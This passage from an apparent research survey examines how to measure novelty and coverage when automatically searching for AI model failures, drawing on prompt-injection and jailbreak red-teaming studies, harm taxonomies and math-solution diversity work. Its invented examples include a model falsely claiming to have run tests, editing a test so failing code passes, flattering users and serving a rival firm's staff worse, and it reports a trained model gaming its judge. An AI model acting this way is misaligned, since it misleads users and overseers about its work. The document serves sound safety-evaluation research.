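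In one case, they edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model. A benchmark based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. With the new method, they found that the edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the drift was probably a side effect of the editing. A second case was a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 statements passed when the prompts were about personality and values, but an average of 10 out of 50 passed when the prompts asked for completions about people and other named entities. The zero suggests that the method doesn't produce false differences, and the contrast shows how much the results depend on the prompts.

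A statement can pass the test without describing the change correctly. In a trial with known changes, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and searched for the difference using prompts written for other personas. Nearly 99% of the prompt groups produced a statement that passed, but on average only 65% produced one that described the right persona. The other statements that passed mostly described related but vaguer traits. They still had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the correct ones, so even a high score is weak evidence that a statement is correct.

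Pope and colleagues also remove duplicates in an unusual way, treating two statements as similar if their scores rise and fall together across the same set of answers. This method can merge statements that have no words in common, which measuring the distance between texts or having a judge read them might not do. However, it will also merge two separate behaviors if they always occur together.

This kind of novelty is narrower than what a search for unknown behaviors needs. A statement can pass because an old behavior became more common. A behavior that both versions share equally won't show up, even if nobody has reported it. Pope and colleagues also note that the method may miss rare failures because it focuses on typical answers.

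### Tests on research ideas

The most direct tests of language models as judges of novelty use research ideas, which human experts can score for comparison. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,381 ideas, each with related work and an expert's novelty score from 1 to 5. The language models it tests avoid both ends of the scale and tend to credit every idea with some novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tests six models on the same benchmark, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and finds a similar pattern, with scores clustered at 3 and 4.

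For a behavior search, the missing low scores are the main concern, because most findings in a long search are probably repeats. If repeats get a 3 and real discoveries a 4, a cutoff between the two might still work, but only if the scores are precise enough to separate them.

*Is this Idea Novel?* also reports that the models' explanations closely resemble the experts', even though the models' scores are often wrong. This weakens one argument for using a model as a judge, because sensible explanations don't show that its verdicts are right. Models that reason at length before answering did consistently better than those that don't, but they also struggled.

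Judge models may be especially likely to overrate the novelty of text that a model wrote. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions generated by models with questions reconstructed from real papers. Judge models consistently rated the generated questions as highly novel and favored them even more strongly in direct comparisons, but human experts disagreed. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports a similar result from a small check with only one person, a computer science professor who compared 30 pairs of ideas, one human and one generated, without knowing which was which. The professor preferred the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel. A model usually writes up the findings of an automated search too, so the same bias could affect how judges rate them.

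An idea can also seem new because nobody has looked for its source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for existing work that the documents resembled, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to rate novelty. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledgment. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching such copying. A behavior search could borrow this approach by having the judge name the closest earlier finding and state what the new one adds before giving a verdict.

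Results on research ideas may not fully carry over to judging model behaviors, because novelty in research depends partly on importance and reviewers have to know a whole field. *NovBench* (2026), which uses 1,684 pairs of papers and expert reviews, finds that current models have a limited grasp of scientific novelty, but a model with that limitation could still recognize that two behaviors are both flattery. However, the benchmark in *Is this Idea Novel?* supplies the related work with each idea, so missing information can't fully explain the errors. The tendency to find some novelty in everything seems likely to carry over, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

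### Missing neighbors, wording and limited knowledge

A judge that compares a finding only with its nearest neighbors can miss a duplicate if the neighbors don't include the original. Suppose the archive holds finding A and many unrelated findings about cooking, and a new finding B repeats A. B's five nearest neighbors may all be about cooking. The judge then correctly labels B as different from all five, and B is added to the archive even though it duplicates A.

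Even a modest rate of such misses matters when most findings are repeats. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 findings are repeats, that retrieval misses the right neighbor 20% of the time, and that the judge otherwise makes no mistakes. The judge then accepts all 100 new findings and 180 repeats, so 64% of the findings marked as new are repeats. The miss rate should fall somewhat as duplicates build up in the archive, since each one gives retrieval another chance to find a match.

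Retrieving more neighbors would help, as would leaving the subject out of the embedded text. Jones and colleagues' sorting procedure mostly avoids retrieval by comparing each run with a running list of categories. The longer of their two lists had only 99 entries, few enough for a model to read in full. But a badly worded category can attract findings that don't belong in it.

The form of the question also affects the answer. Sinhahajari and colleagues found a stronger preference in direct comparisons. The choice of judge matters too. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the novelty checker for every searcher, which makes the runs comparable but gives them all the same bias. Jones and colleagues combined the scores of three judges when they checked the quality of their rewritten requests. On whether a request was still harmless, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 92.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 32.8%. Pairs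 of judges agreed on between 36% and 61% of 1,271 evaluations. Combining scores makes the result less dependent on any one judge, but with this much disagreement, the choice of judges still largely determines the outcome. The order of the items is easier to deal with. The study with the professor shuffled the ideas in each pair, and a developer could also run each comparison in both orders and send conflicting answers to a person.

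A judge's assessment of novelty is also limited by what it knows. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and the version of Llama 3 8B that Lu and colleagues tested came out in July 2024. In one task, the Llama model repeated itself until it ran out of space. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are familiar in smaller models but call them genuine new discoveries for GPT-4o, since it could not have known about this model. They are new to the searcher, but a developer with a list of known failures would classify them as a known type. If the same model both searches and judges, it may also overlook the same things in both roles.

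Giving the judge outside material, such as published reports of known behaviors, would reduce this problem, and people could check its judgments by looking for earlier cases. The professor needed about five hours for 30 pairs, or ten minutes each. At that pace, a person could compare 100 of the 1,330 accepted tasks with their closest matches in about 17 hours, enough to estimate roughly how often the judge accepted a repeat.

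## Novelty and coverage measured against a list of known categories

A developer can avoid the open question of whether a finding is new by fixing a list of categories in advance. The judge model then only has to decide which entry a finding matches, and coverage becomes a simple fraction:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed categories with at least one finding}}{\text{all listed categories}}$$

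A finding can be new to the search, because it is the first in its category, or new to the list, because it fits none of the listed categories. Most published methods measure only whether a finding is new to the search.

Lists avoid the main weakness of distances between texts. Findings A and B (the wrong proof and the cook's wrong conversion) both belong to the category of telling users what they want to hear, so once the search has found A, B adds nothing to coverage, even though their texts differ. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) makes the same point about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Trivial edits to the planted text can inflate embedding distances without changing its category.

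A published list also makes results easier to compare and check. If a developer reports that a search covered 12 of 15 categories, a reader can see which three are missing, ask for the transcripts behind the other 12 and relabel them. Anyone with the texts can recompute a mean pairwise distance of 0.83, but they can't tell from it what the search missed.

Going through a list can also expose failures that a free search misses. A target is only as robust as its weakest category. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands a determined attacker who is restricted to category c. If S is the set of categories a test tries and C is the full set, then

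$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

so the test overstates robustness unless S happens to include the weakest category. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's testing of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to stay within a single type of injection, the model withstood it in only 36%. The restricted attacker had fewer options and still did better, so the free search can't have exhausted that type.

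### Where the lists come from

In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a list of 15 harm categories and 57 subcategories to study more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 language models. They started from the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and from safety standards by MLCommons (an industry group), NIST (the US standards agency) and a Chinese national committee. They compared these with earlier safety benchmarks, kept the categories that came up repeatedly and merged near-duplicates.

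This rule would tend to exclude a harm that only one source had thought of. The resulting list contains harms that companies and standards bodies already agree on, so it works better as a shared standard than as a way to find unknown harms.

Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, uses 14 categories. Meta took 13 of them from an MLCommons hazard list and added one for the abuse of code interpreters. All 14 have at least a partial counterpart among HarmProfile's 15, but this is weak evidence of independent agreement because both lists draw on MLCommons. HarmProfile's category for attacks on AI models has no clear counterpart in Llama Guard 3, which also covers little of HarmProfile's misinformation category beyond false information about elections.

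The two lists have almost the same number of categories, but the boundaries between categories differ. Llama Guard 3's "non-violent crimes" includes fraud, drug crimes, unlicensed firearms and hacking, which HarmProfile divides among four categories. HarmProfile's "sexual content" includes the sexual abuse of children, which Llama Guard 3 lists separately. If a search found only that the target would write a phishing email, it would cover 7.1% of Llama Guard 3's categories, 6.7% of HarmProfile's categories and 1.8% of HarmProfile's subcategories.

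Damianakis and Psounis use a different kind of list, PIAtlas, from their earlier work, which classifies prompt injections by how the planted text is constructed. It is based on a simplified account of how a language model gets from text to action through six decisions, such as whose text it is reading and whether to treat it as an instruction. Each decision has one class, and the classes divide into techniques and sub-techniques. They require that the entries not overlap, so that it is clear which one to credit for a success. Harm lists separate their categories less strictly. HarmProfile, for example, puts money laundering under "illicit activity" and a market manipulation scheme under "fraud", and the embeddings of texts in these two categories partly overlap.

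| List | Size | Built from | What an entry describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmProfile | 15 categories, 57 subcategories | Safety standards, company policies, earlier benchmarks | The content of a harmful text |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 categories | The MLCommons hazard list, with one addition | The content of a reply |
| PIAtlas | 6 classes, 34 techniques, 132 sub-techniques | A simplified model of how language models process text | How a prompt injection is constructed |

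Neither harm list has an obvious place for finding C, in which the model claimed to have run tests, or finding E, in which it edited a test so that failing code would pass. Both lists deal mainly with harmful content that a person might get from a model. A search could cover either list completely without testing whether the model is honest about its own work.

### Filling a grid

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) uses lists to guide the search as well as to score it. A list of risk categories and a list of attack styles (ways of putting the request) form the two sides of a grid. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for one combination. In each round, the system picks a cell, has a language model rewrite a stored prompt to fit that cell's risk category and attack style, and tries the result on the target model. The new prompt goes into the cell if the cell is empty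 or if the prompt is more effective than the one already there.

The search compares prompts only within the same cell, so it keeps a weak success in an otherwise empty cell even when another cell holds a stronger one. It therefore can't fill its archive with hundreds of versions of its best attack.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar grid to train attacker models. The grid combines Llama Guard 3's 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, one of which is a request with no disguise. Coverage is the share of the 154 cells that contain a prompt.

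They argue that earlier methods promoted the wrong kind of diversity by rewarding distance between prompts. Two prompts can have very different embeddings and still involve the same harm in the same style, so a set of prompts with diverse embeddings may cover few risk categories. Methods that accept a new prompt only if it is far enough from the old ones also need a threshold, which is hard to choose because a high threshold excludes good prompts and a low one lets in near-copies.

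Data from Ma and colleagues support the argument. They measured the diversity of each model's texts by wording (with Self-BLEU), distance from each text to its 16 nearest neighbors, and share of topics covered. The three measures correlated with each other at only 0.47 to 0.51. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored high on wording but substantially lower on the other two, so its texts varied more in language than in subject.

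Wang and colleagues report a 27.63% improvement in coverage over earlier methods. This is weaker evidence, because they trained their attackers to fill this grid, while the earlier methods were designed for other goals.

The grid also mixes behaviors with triggers, since the risk category describes what the target produced and the attack style describes the input. Coverage of 50%, or 77 cells, could mean that the search found all 11 styles for seven risk categories and nothing for the other seven, or that it found five or six styles for every category. Coverage of the 14 risk categories on their own is more useful to someone who wants to know what the target does wrong.

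### Success rate and coverage

A search that succeeds often can still find few kinds of failure. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for prompt-injection vulnerabilities in AI agents. The paper counts a vulnerability as unique if it is a distinct combination of consequence, injection method and environment (such as a mailbox or a calendar) and at least one test of it succeeded. The system's "explore" component proposes tests of new combinations, and its "exploit" component proposes tests that follow up on promising ones. The paper reports searches run with each component alone and with both.

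| Components used | Success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Of the two single-component searches, the one with the higher success rate found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the exploit component, which could work only on candidates from an initial analysis of the target, so some of its narrowness came from the design. But the example still shows that ranking searches by success rate can give the opposite order from ranking them by the number of vulnerabilities found.

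The count depends on the unit used. If one method produces the same consequence through a mailbox, a calendar and a chat channel, it counts as three vulnerabilities. The system also generates the possible consequences and some of the methods separately for each target, so there is no fixed total to divide by. A count of 96 for one agent therefore can't be compared directly with a count of 60 for another.

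He and colleagues also measure how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread, which coverage ignores. For K categories with shares p of the findings, they calculate

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

which is 1 when all categories have equal shares and 0 when one category has everything. If ten findings fall into three categories as eight, one and one, coverage is 100%, but this measure is only 0.58. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the searcher, the value for consequences was 0.90. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it was 0.59, because the successes were concentrated on fewer consequences.

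### Searching and scoring with the same list

Damianakis and Psounis's AutoPI goes through PIAtlas entry by entry and tries to produce a working injection for each one. PIAtlas also supplies the categories for scoring, so a high score could reflect how AutoPI produced its injections rather than how much they differ.

To guard against this, Damianakis and Psounis label every method's successes with the same procedure. Claude Opus 5.5 labels each text in three independent runs, given only the text, not the method that produced it or the entry it was supposed to follow. A label counts if at least two runs assign it. The average overlap between two runs (shared labels divided by all labels used) was 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques, so finer categories were harder to apply consistently.

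Hiding the intended entry made a difference, because only 73% of the labeled successes from AutoPI's pass through the list showed the sub-technique AutoPI had targeted. If the score had relied on the intended sub-technique, about a quarter of these credits would have been wrong.

With Qwen3.6-35B as the target, AutoPI's successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques. None of the three other methods covered more than 22, although one of them succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI.

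Damianakis and Psounis then checked whether AutoPI still led when each method had the same number of successes. With 98 each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and the best rival 20.4. The gap is probably smaller because many of AutoPI's extra techniques worked only a few times, so a sample of 98 tends to miss them. When they left out scenarios that a standard attack could already break, the gap widened, with AutoPI at 26.0 and the best rival at 20.8.

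They also compared the methods without PIAtlas, using embedding distances and the Vendi score. Over all scenarios, AutoPI matched the best rival under one embedding model and trailed it under another. It led under both when they left out the easy scenarios. Together, the checks suggest that AutoPI finds a wider range of injections, but by a smaller margin than 31 to 22.

A smaller benchmark showed a problem with counting several labels per text. With eight successes each, one rival covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI only 8.8. The rival's texts had about five labels each, while AutoPI's had fewer than two. At small sample sizes, this way of counting favors texts that combine many techniques, even if the texts are similar to each other.

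### What full coverage can miss

In the main AutoPI comparison, the four methods together reached all 34 techniques in PIAtlas, so their combined coverage is 100%. That figure would be the same however many techniques PIAtlas omitted.

The same can happen with behaviors. Findings A, C and E cover the developer's whole list, so the coverage score is 100% whether or not it includes finding F, that the model helps a rival firm's staff less well.

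How F is categorized depends on the labeling procedure. Llama Guard 3 assigns a category only to replies it judges unsafe. Each of F's conversations contains a harmless answer that is slightly worse than it should be, so the classifier would probably judge them all safe and give F no category.

Other procedures force F into the nearest category. In Wang and colleagues' archive, each prompt goes to the risk category with the highest probability, even if that probability is low. A judge that had to choose from HarmProfile's list might well put F in the subcategory "other-group discrimination", since the rival's employees are a group. But that subcategory belongs to hate and discrimination, so F would be grouped with far more obviously hostile texts. If the search had already filled the subcategory, nobody would have a reason to look at F.

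A grid that keeps only the best finding in each cell would make this worse. F is mild, so the system would discard it in favor of almost any other finding in the same cell. If the developer later added a category for unequal treatment of customers, the system would have no stored case of F to move into it.

People who publish lists of categories generally don't claim that the lists are complete. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their 57 subcategories leave out some harms, including culturally specific ones and those involving images or other media. Damianakis and Psounis note that the denominator of their fraction will grow as researchers catalog new techniques. "Three of three listed categories" is an accurate result, but shortening it to "full coverage" is misleading because there may be behaviors that no list names.

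### Leaving room for unlisted findings

The simplest remedy is to add a "none of these" class to the judge's options. The judge could choose it directly, or the developer could assign it whenever no listed category reaches a minimum probability.

The "none of these" class can be useful even if the judge makes many mistakes. Suppose that ten of 1,000 findings belong to no listed category. The judge correctly puts eight of them in "none of these", but it also puts 5% of the other 990 there. A person then has to read about 58 findings instead of 1,000, and eight of them are new. The other two new findings would be hard to recover because the judge assigned them to listed categories.

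The real error rates could be higher than this. A judge given a list may choose the closest category even when it fits poorly, especially if the categories have broad names. The judge would probably put F in the leftover class only after seeing several customers' conversations together.

"None of these" also shouldn't count as a category when calculating coverage, because a single finding would make it count as covered, whether it contains one new behavior or forty.

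The developer can instead use the leftovers to revise the list. Someone reads them, groups similar ones and adds a category for each group. Jones and colleagues automated this by letting GPT-5 add a category whenever an agent's harmful run fitted none of the existing ones. A person would probably be slower but could check that a proposed category isn't just an old one with a new trigger.

Revising the list makes scores from different dates harder to compare, because a new category can lower the coverage of an old search. The developer can handle this by numbering each version of the list, keeping all the findings and relabeling them after every revision. Damianakis and Psounis make such relabeling possible by releasing every injection that AutoPI generated. A grid that has discarded its weaker findings can't be relabeled in the same way.

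### Lists learned from the findings

A developer can also have an algorithm draw up the list from the findings themselves. Ma and colleagues do this within their harm categories. They use BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar embeddings and treats each group as a topic. If T is the set of topics found and X_m is the set of texts from model m, the model's topic coverage is

$$D_{\text{topic}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : \text{some } x \in X_m \text{ belongs to } t\}|}{|T|}$$

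No model covered more than half of the topics. The total includes only topics that at least one model in the study produced, so a topic that every model missed doesn't lower any model's coverage. Adding another model to the study could add topics to the total and so lower the coverage of all the others.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a search that stops finding new topics has found every topic the model can produce. They collected more than 5,000 texts in one subcategory, hate based on protected characteristics, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The number of distinct topics rose quickly at first but leveled off at around 3,000 texts. Two other models showed the same pattern. They then had GPT-5.5 suggest 100 topics the search had not found, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced valid texts for all 100.

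They conclude that the plateau reflected the limits of the search rather than the model. This seems right, though the perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their checks for a valid text cover its format, length, label and duplicate names, so a text can pass without differing much from earlier ones. Still, even if half of the 100 topics were variations on old ones, the search would have stopped finding new topics while at least 50 remained.

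Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, learned a list of parts instead of whole categories. They wanted to know whether new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, contain new ideas or recombine old ones. From 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, they extracted 16,901 "skills", each describing one element of how a jailbreak works. They then used dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of parts that can approximate a much larger collection when combined a few at a time. If s represents a skill and the d's are the parts, the method looks for weights w such that

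$$s \approx \sum_{j} w_j d_j$$

with most of the weights equal to zero. The resulting dictionary has about 397 parts, each with a name and a definition.

To test it, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks that appeared before August 15, 2024, and used it to rebuild the skills in later attacks. Rebuilding each skill took only about five to seven parts on average. A score for how well the parts explained the unseen skills rose as the dictionary drew on more attacks, then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, apparently out of 5. They take this as evidence that new attacks are becoming less novel.

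The result is plausible, but the test was fairly easy. The later attacks span only about three months, and researchers often build on each other's published work, so we should expect some similarity. A dictionary of 397 parts also allows about five trillion combinations of six, which leaves a lot of room to approximate something unfamiliar. And a high average score could hide a few skills that the dictionary explains badly, which matter most in a search for novelty.

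Those badly explained cases suggest a measure of novelty. One could score a finding by the error that remains after the best rebuild:

$$\text{novelty}(s) = \left\lVert s - \sum_{j} w_j d_j \right\rVert$$

Novelty is usually measured as the distance to the nearest earlier finding, which compares a new finding with each old one separately. The rebuild error compares it with combinations of old parts, so a finding that only joins two familiar elements would score low. Dabas and colleagues use their dictionary to train models to resist attacks, not to flag new findings. But Damianakis and Psounis mention a 2026 system, ReTA, that builds on this work and rewards its attacker for injections that known parts explain poorly.

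It is still unclear whether a large error indicates a new kind of behavior, because it could also come from odd phrasing or a badly written summary. A developer could test this by removing one known category of behavior from the data, relearning the dictionary, and using it to reconstruct findings that were not in the training data. If large errors do indicate new behavior, findings from the removed category should have clearly larger errors than unseen findings from the remaining categories.

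Even if the measure passed that test, it could miss finding F. A good dictionary of behaviors would probably include "gives a weaker answer than it could" and "treats people differently depending on their group". Together these describe F quite well, so the rebuild error would be small even though the developer has never seen the behavior.

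## Whether any measure separates a new category from a reworded known one

A useful measure of novelty has to place two wordings of the same behavior closer together than two behaviors that differ in kind. Finding B (the cook's wrong conversion) should be closer to finding A (the student's wrong proof) than to finding C, in which the target model claimed to have run tests. That should still hold after someone rewrites the report of B in different words.

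To turn this into a number, one can repeatedly draw one pair of findings from the same category and one pair from different categories, and check which pair is farther apart. If d is the distance between the two findings in a pair, the measure's score is

$$C = \Pr\big[\,d(\text{different-category pair}) > d(\text{same-category pair})\,\big]$$

A score of 1 means the measure always gets the order right, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. The calculation needs pairs that people have already labeled as the same or different in kind. EmbDivBench had no such labels because it used the topics of Wikipedia articles as its categories. The rebuild error based on *Adversarial Déjà Vu* would also have to pass this test before anyone used it to flag new behaviors.

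### Eighty pairs of mathematical solutions

Mathematics has a closely similar problem, because two correct solutions can use the same idea in different words or different ideas in similar words. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem, or their viewpoint (for example, coordinates instead of classical geometry).

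Lee, Kim and colleagues took 20 problems from a standard collection called MATH and chose four pairs of correct, model-written solutions for each. They labeled two of the four pairs as sharing an approach and the other two as not. Seventeen graduate students then judged the 80 pairs without seeing those labels. Two students judged each pair and agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest.

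Two people guessing at random would agree on about half of the pairs, so 80% agreement is good but not overwhelming. Agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. Even with a written definition, people often disagreed about whether two geometry solutions differed in kind.

Lee, Kim and colleagues compared these labels with two common measures, the share of two-word sequences that two texts do not have in common and the cosine distance between their embeddings. Both measures sometimes placed solutions with the same approach far apart and solutions with different approaches close together. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method with similar notation. Both measures placed the two discriminant solutions farther apart than the pair that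 used different methods.

Part of the trouble is that nearly all solutions to a problem share some text, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. The median problem had a 61.2% overlap in words among its correct solutions, and both measures did substantially worse on problems with more overlap.

The other part is wording, which Lee, Kim and colleagues tested by producing three rewritten versions of each solution at each of two levels. The lighter rewrites changed only local wording or notation, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. The heavier ones also changed the overall presentation. Light rewriting alone pushed same-approach pairs farther apart than the original different-approach pairs, and heavier rewriting added little further distance.

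This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the measures because only the same-approach pairs had been rewritten. Rewriting the different-approach pairs would probably have increased the distance between them too, and might have restored the right order. But a behavior search can easily create the same imbalance, because a searcher rewarded for distance has an incentive to reword its old successes, while the first report of a new behavior has not been reworded.

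### A judge model on the same pairs

Lee, Kim and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort solutions into groups by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. On the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed, it made only two mistakes.

These figures imply that the judge matched the final label on six of the 16 disputed pairs. Sixteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the judge's 85% agreement seems to come mostly from the clear cases. It may be much less useful on borderline findings like D, where the target claimed to have read a file it couldn't open.

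In early trials, the judge put solutions that used the same idea into separate groups because they differed in notation, formatting or checking steps. The final prompt lists surface differences to ignore and instructs the judge to merge groups when in doubt and to compare every pair of groups again before answering. Lee, Kim and colleagues wrote the prompt using a separate set of labeled solutions, so the 85% comes from a fair test. But the prompt reflects their view of what counts as a different approach. If it had set a lower bar for separating groups, the judge would have counted more approaches in the same solutions.

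With the judge's groupings as labels, they could test five measures on far more solutions. In each test, they compared two sets of four solutions, one of which covered one more approach than the other, and checked whether the measure gave the set with more approaches a higher diversity score. The measures did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. The pattern was the same with other embedding models and on a harder set of problems.

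Arithmetic explains some of this drop. Suppose a perfect measure gives a distance of 0 to two solutions with the same approach and 1 to two with different approaches. A set of four solutions contains six pairs. With one approach, the average distance is 0. With two approaches, split evenly, four of the six pairs differ and the average is 0.67. A third approach raises it only to 0.83, and a fourth to 1. The second approach adds four times as much to the score as the third, so noise can more easily hide the gain from the third.

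Lee, Kim and colleagues checked whether averaging caused the failure by comparing single pairs of solutions. Embedding distance was the weakest measure for each of the three models that wrote the solutions. A more elaborate method, in which a language model breaks each solution into steps before embedding them, didn't beat counting two-word sequences. They blame the distances themselves. The distances are clearly poor, but averaging them over a set seems to make them worse.

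The finer comparisons matter most for a behavior search, because a developer with 30 known categories wants to know whether a new batch of findings adds a thirty-first.

### What happens when novelty becomes a reward

A measure that works on ordinary text can fail once a model is trained to maximize it. Lee, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. Three others also rewarded variety in embeddings, wording or equations, respectively. GPT-5.2 then counted the approaches in samples of 16 correct solutions.

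| Reward used in training | Average number of approaches, 3B model | Average number of approaches, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Correct answers and varied embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Correct answers and varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Correct answers and varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every kind of training reduced the number of approaches. With the smaller model, rewarding varied embeddings or equations did slightly better than rewarding correct answers alone, but with the larger model, every reward for variety did worse.

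The variety rewards did affect the text. In the run that rewarded varied wording, the model learned to write up the same ideas in more ways, and 80.6% of the later gain in textual diversity came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach.

An obvious remedy is to reward the judge's verdict directly. Lee, Kim and colleagues used a cheaper judge for this, an open model from the Qwen family with 35 billion parameters, and trained only the 3B model. The judge sorted each batch of correct solutions by approach, and a solution in a group of size n earned a bonus of

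$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A solution earned 1 if no other solution shared its approach, while four solutions that shared an approach earned 0.5 each. A second version smoothed this formula to allow for the small number of solutions in each batch, and a third used 1/n.

| Reward used in training (3B model) | Approaches counted by GPT-5.2 | Approaches counted by the training judge |
|---|---|---|
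| None (the original model) | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| With bonus 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| With smoothed bonus | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| With bonus 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches when the model had been trained with the Qwen judge's bonus than when it had been trained on correct answers alone. GPT-5.2 had also counted more approaches than the Qwen judge in the original model, but it counted fewer than the Qwen judge in every model trained on that judge's verdicts. Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned to satisfy the preferences of the judge that trained it.

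The reversal supports this, though the exploitation was modest. Even by the training judge's count, the bonus produced only slightly more approaches than rewarding correct answers alone, and in one version it produced fewer. The training judge's count stayed fairly steady while the other judge's count fell. The result comes from one small model, so a larger model or a better judge might behave differently.

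Lu and colleagues' capability search used a judge only to filter proposals. This puts less pressure on the judge because the searcher's weights don't change, although the judge's mistakes still influence later proposals. A developer can at least use a different judge model for the final count. When Lee, Kim and colleagues trained with the first bonus, the training judge's count fell by 18% and GPT-5.2's fell by 38%, so relying on the training judge alone would have missed more than half of the loss.

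### From solutions to behaviors

Shared text and rewording should also cause errors in behavior searches. The problem with rewards should occur there too, because a model rewarded for looking different will find the easiest way to do so.

Distances may do even worse on behaviors than on solutions. All the solutions in a comparison addressed the same problem, while two findings of one behavior can differ in subject as well as in wording. A solution also contains everything needed to identify its approach, but a single reply like the one in finding C doesn't contain everything needed to identify the behavior.

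On the other hand, some behaviors, such as flattery and deleting files, differ much more than two ways of solving a quadratic equation do, and a judge should have little trouble separating them. The 85% figure could therefore be too high or too low for behaviors, and a developer would have to measure it again.

Pope and colleagues' persona trial and Damianakis and Psounis's repeated labeling address parts of the problem, but neither team compared reworded pairs with pairs that differ in kind. A direct test on behaviors would follow the mathematical one. The developer would state a grain (how finely to divide behaviors into categories), have two people label pairs of confirmed findings, and check how often they agreed. A model would then reword the reports, and the searcher would reproduce some of the behaviors in new settings, which gives two kinds of same-category pair. The score C could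 be calculated for each measure on each kind separately. A summary-based embedding might work on reworded reports but fail on new settings, and a single average would hide the difference.

The mathematical labels also track something useful besides the annotators' opinions. Lee, Kim and colleagues gave three models equal numbers of candidate solutions that covered more or fewer approaches, and found that covering more led to better results when a procedure chose or combined the answers. Categories of behavior need this kind of outside check even more, because there is no agreed definition of when two behaviors differ.

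### No count without a grain

Labels need to specify how broad each category is, because people reading the same reports of the six invented findings can count three, four or five categories.

| How A to D are grouped | Categories | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, as telling the user something false | A, B, C and D together; E; F | 3 |
| Paired, as flattery and as false claims about work | A and B; C and D; E; F | 4 |
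| C and D split, as an invented action and an invented input | A and B; C; D; E; F | 5 |

None of these rows contains a factual mistake. Six items can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and although most would be silly here, several besides these three are defensible. For example, someone could put E with C because both give a false impression that the code works.

The grain also determines which answers count as errors when testing a measure. If an embedding puts C and D far apart, that is a mistake under the second row of the table, where they are two cases of one behavior, but correct under the third. Relabeling the pairs can therefore raise or lower a score of 0.8 for C, even though the measure and the texts haven't changed. It would also change any estimate of coverage.

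Looking for the grouping that best reflects how similar the findings really are may not avoid the choice. Philosophers have studied this idea at length, and much of what they found is discouraging.

### Goodman's argument and the ugly duckling

In his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", the philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the notion of similarity, including the idea that two things are more similar the more properties they share.

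Goodman treats a property as just the class of things that have it. If findings A, B and F (the weaker help for a rival firm's staff) were the only things that existed, they would form seven classes, and one could find a description for each.

| Class | A description that fits exactly these findings |
|---|---|
| A | It involved a proof |
| B | It involved cooking |
| F | It depended on the user's employer |
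| A and B | It called a wrong answer correct |
| A and F | It did not involve cooking |
| B and F | It did not involve a proof |
| A, B and F | It happened in a conversation with a user |

A and B, the two cases of flattery, share two properties. In both, the model called a wrong answer correct, and both happened in a conversation. F, a case of discrimination, also shares two properties with A, since neither involved cooking and both happened in a conversation. F shares two with B as well. By this count, the two cases of flattery are no more like each other than they are like the case of discrimination.

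The result doesn't depend on having three findings. With n things, any two of them share

$$2^{n-2} \quad \text{of} \quad 2^{n}-1$$

properties. With all six findings, every pair shares 16 of 63.

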